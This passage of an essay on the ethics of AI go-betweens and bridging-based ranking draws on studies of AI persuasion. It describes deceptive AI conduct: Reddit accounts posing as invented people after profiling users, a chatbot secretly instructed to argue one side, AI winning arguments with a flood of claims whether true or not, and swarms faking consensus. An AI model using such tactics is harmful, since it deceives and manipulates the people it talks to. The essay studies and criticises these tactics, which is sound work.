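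Manipulators can lie, but they can also exploit people's wish to conform, for example by telling them that others have already decided. Susser and colleagues do not count nutrition labels as manipulation, because the labels help people think. They do think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers. A reordered feed resembles the cafeteria, because readers see what is at the top and cannot easily find out what the platform moved down. Manipulation may still be justified if its benefit outweighs its harm.

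In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because much of it happens openly. In one of his examples, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes the same objection, citing nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a salesman's trick would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it, so whether the salesman manipulates would depend on how alert the customer is.

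According to Klenk, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. He first called this "careless influence", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same go-between. Suppose a bot announces that it wants Democrats and Republicans to like each other, then flatters both. Susser and colleagues would probably not call it manipulative, because it hides nothing, but Klenk would, because flattery gives people no reason to like their opponents. If a bot instead secretly passed each side the other's best arguments, Klenk would not object to its method, though Susser and colleagues might object to the secrecy.

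### Five questions about a go-between

The two accounts and the ordinary idea of a mediator suggest five questions:

- **Do people know that an agent is at work, and what it is trying to do?** If they do not, its influence is hidden in the sense that Susser and colleagues describe.
- **Did they agree to it?** People can agree to join a study or a website without agreeing to a particular kind of influence.
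- **Who chose its goal?** An operator who has already decided what people should think has less reason to care whether they see good grounds for it.
- **Does it treat the groups alike?** A go-between that works for one side is an advocate.
- **Can people leave?** An agent that they cannot avoid comes closer to coercion.

### The Reddit experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose comment changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling the forum's users or moderators.

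According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of comment. Generic comments used only the post. For personalized comments, a language model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

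Personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%. People who replied directly to a post earned one 3% of the time. The personalized comments did better than 98% of the forum's experts, defined as frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

The AI comments clearly did well by the forum's own standard, but the researchers randomized only the kind of AI comment, so the comparison with people was not randomized. They also excluded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061, and people who delete their posts may react differently from those who do not. A delta is a public gesture made soon after reading a comment, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change of opinion. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, added almost nothing, since the delta rates for personalized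 and generic comments were too close to tell apart.

The moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The posters had asked for counterarguments, so they knew that commenters would try to persuade them. But some comments described experiences that nobody had lived through. These comments fit both accounts of manipulation, because they depended on a false belief and because an invented experience gives nobody a real reason to change their mind.

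The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator, but told the moderators that it could not block publication and that the study's insights outweighed its risks, which the commission considered minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish. Reddit made "formal legal demands" against them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

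The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a different design, testing its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. They also said they gladly help researchers who ask first. However, a test on old posts cannot show whether a poster would really have changed their mind.

The lasting damage may be to the forum. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots and, if not, whether the community could still serve its purpose. People use the forum to ask their opponents for arguments, so it already provides the kind of contact between opposing sides that other researchers have tried to create.

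### Faking agreement

The Zurich researchers report that nobody on the forum raised the concern that an AI had written the researchers' comments. A 2026 article in *Science* warned that swarms of AI agents could go further by posing as many independent people and faking agreement among them. The agents would not have to argue well, because people tend to conform. Someone who sees 40 strangers from both parties endorse a claim may reasonably take that as evidence for it, even though one operator could control all 40 accounts.

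This threatens bridging as agreement more than the other kinds, because bridging-based ranking depends on the approval it counts being genuine. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, found that coordinated raters could fake cross-group agreement on some Community Notes, and X has added defenses against this.

### What hidden persuasion achieves

How effective hidden influence is and whether it is wrong are separate questions. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a fully autonomous person can still fall for manipulation, so researchers have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does.

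Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing hidden persuasion in everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single conversation at the end with a bot that argued openly.

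| | Hidden arguing for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical amount said about basic income in a conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Rise in the sense that the bot was trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

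The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and the 0.034 is only just significant. One reason is that there were few openings to present the argument, so only a third of the group had encountered it after five weeks. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

The hidden group's effect was small partly because the assigned argument came up rarely, but also because a brief aside is a weak argument. Being in that group raised the chance of hearing the argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on people who heard it because of their assignment (the complier effect) is 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

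The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later and cancelled a planned follow-up. The effect of hidden arguing seemed to fade. People whose conversations had given the bot an opening in the day before the survey differed from the control groups by 0.099 standard deviations, compared with 0.059 for those whose conversations had given it an opening at any time in the previous week. The researchers caution that these groups were not randomly assigned.

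An earlier test on the same service was less reassuring. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present social media favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can therefore change attitudes when the conversation is already about the subject. A political mediator's conversations normally are, so it would have the opportunities to persuade that the everyday chatbot lacked.

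Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so they expect even smaller effects on polarized issues. But participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, which may have made them more guarded. Even this mild treatment led people in the hidden group to rate the service as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The researchers also argue that outsiders could detect such a scheme by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

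### How persuasive AI can be

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a persuader, without being told whether it was human. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and the researchers measured the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political.

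| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

During the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

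The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A platform could apply the same limits to an automated mediator, though they would make it less informative.

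The quantity of claims mattered much more than their accuracy. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. Although they had consented to the experiments, they could not have protected themselves from a bot that argued dishonestly.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. The difference in donations had disappeared.

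### The questions applied

The table applies four of the questions to the main experiments and to Community Notes.

| Agent | Did people know? | Did they agree? | Were the groups treated alike? | Could they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book-site bot (Aiello and colleagues) | No | No | No opposing groups | They could ignore its suggestions |
| Bots in network games (Shirado and Christakis) | In some groups | To a game | No, defectors lost ties | They could decline offers |
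| Bots retweeting the other party (Bail and colleagues) | About the bot, not its content | Yes, for pay | Yes | They could unfollow |
| Bots posing as Londoners (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | No, one side only | They could unfollow |
| Offers of the other side's news (Levy) | Yes | Yes | Yes | They could unsubscribe |
| Reordered feeds (Stray and colleagues) | About the browser extension | Yes | Same rules for both | They could remove it |
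| DiscussIt (Combs and colleagues) | Not about its purpose | To test an app | Yes | They could stop chatting |
| Rewriting assistant (Argyle and colleagues) | Yes, those it advised | To a chat | Yes | They could send their own words |
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | They read and ranked its statements | Yes | Nearly | They could vote against a statement |
| Community Notes | Yes, the code is public | Raters did, readers did not | Depends on who counts as neutral | Raters can stop |
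| Reddit accounts (*Can AI Change Your View?*) | No | To arguments, not to AI | Yes, they opposed every view | They could ignore comments |
| Hidden chatbot instruction (Velez and colleagues) | That they might meet persuasion | To that | Yes, it opposed every view | They could stop using it |

Researchers chose the goal in the experiments, and X chose it for Community Notes. Participants controlled at most the details, such as which message to send when using the rewriting assistant. None of these studies tested Ovadya's proposal that the affected users should decide the goal democratically.

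One alternative is to judge an agent's influence against an outside standard. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose DeliberationBench, which compares how a language model shifts opinions with how they shifted in Deliberative Polls, where citizens discuss an issue at length. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six models and found that the models substantially influenced participants' opinions. The standard's main advantage is that it does not come from the model's developer, but it assumes that a well-run discussion among citizens moves people in the right direction.

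The Twitter bots that posed as Londoners are the worst case, because they deceived people on one side of an issue to move them toward the other. The Reddit accounts were fairer because they treated everyone alike, but they were no more honest, so equal treatment by itself is a weak safeguard.

Secrecy also seems to have been unnecessary in many cases. In the network games, the separating strategy still worked when players knew which neighbors were bots, and people warmed to the other party after talking to opponents they knew were artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But senior members of the Korean groups discounted arguments because a machine had posted them, and DiscussIt might have attracted far fewer users if its invitation had mentioned talking politics with an opponent. A company launching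 such an app could tell people the app's purpose when they joined, but it would lose those least willing to meet the other side.

### Does bridging itself mute dissent?

Bridging could steer people even if everyone involved is honest. A ranking by cross-group approval pushes down claims that one side rejects, whether or not they are true. In the 1850s, such a ranking would have placed the case against slavery low, because slaveholders would have voted it down. People who want to be heard would learn to say less controversial things, and readers would not know what they were missing. On Klenk's account, bridging is manipulative if a platform uses it to make people feel more united without caring whether the posts give them reasons to feel that way.

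Advocates reply that a platform has to put posts in some order, and that ranking by engagement already steers people, usually toward hostility. This is a good argument that today's feeds are not neutral, but it does not justify every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into people and uses this to push a rival for a job out of the door. He could not avoid some bumping, but that does not excuse the push. Likewise, a platform that orders posts to change how people feel still has to defend that choice.

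Another reply is that bridging aims to make conflict less destructive, not to end it. The experiments with conversations and news subscriptions mostly support this, since people's feelings about opponents often changed even when their opinions did not. Contact and exposure therefore seem to allow dissent.

The objection is stronger when bridging means agreement, since groups using the Habermas Machine drifted toward the majority and Community Notes raters showed signs of conformity. Tessler and colleagues propose letting a group statement record disagreement, and Milli and colleagues propose ranking posts within each topic. Neither remedy helps true claims that one side rejects, such as those in the accurate election notes that never appeared on X.

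Defenders of Community Notes can argue that a failed note silences nobody, since the post it was meant to correct stays up and the note remains in the public data. A bridging feed has no such public record, but its operator could publish a list of the posts that the ranking moved down most, so that people could see which arguments they were missing and object to the ranking rule.
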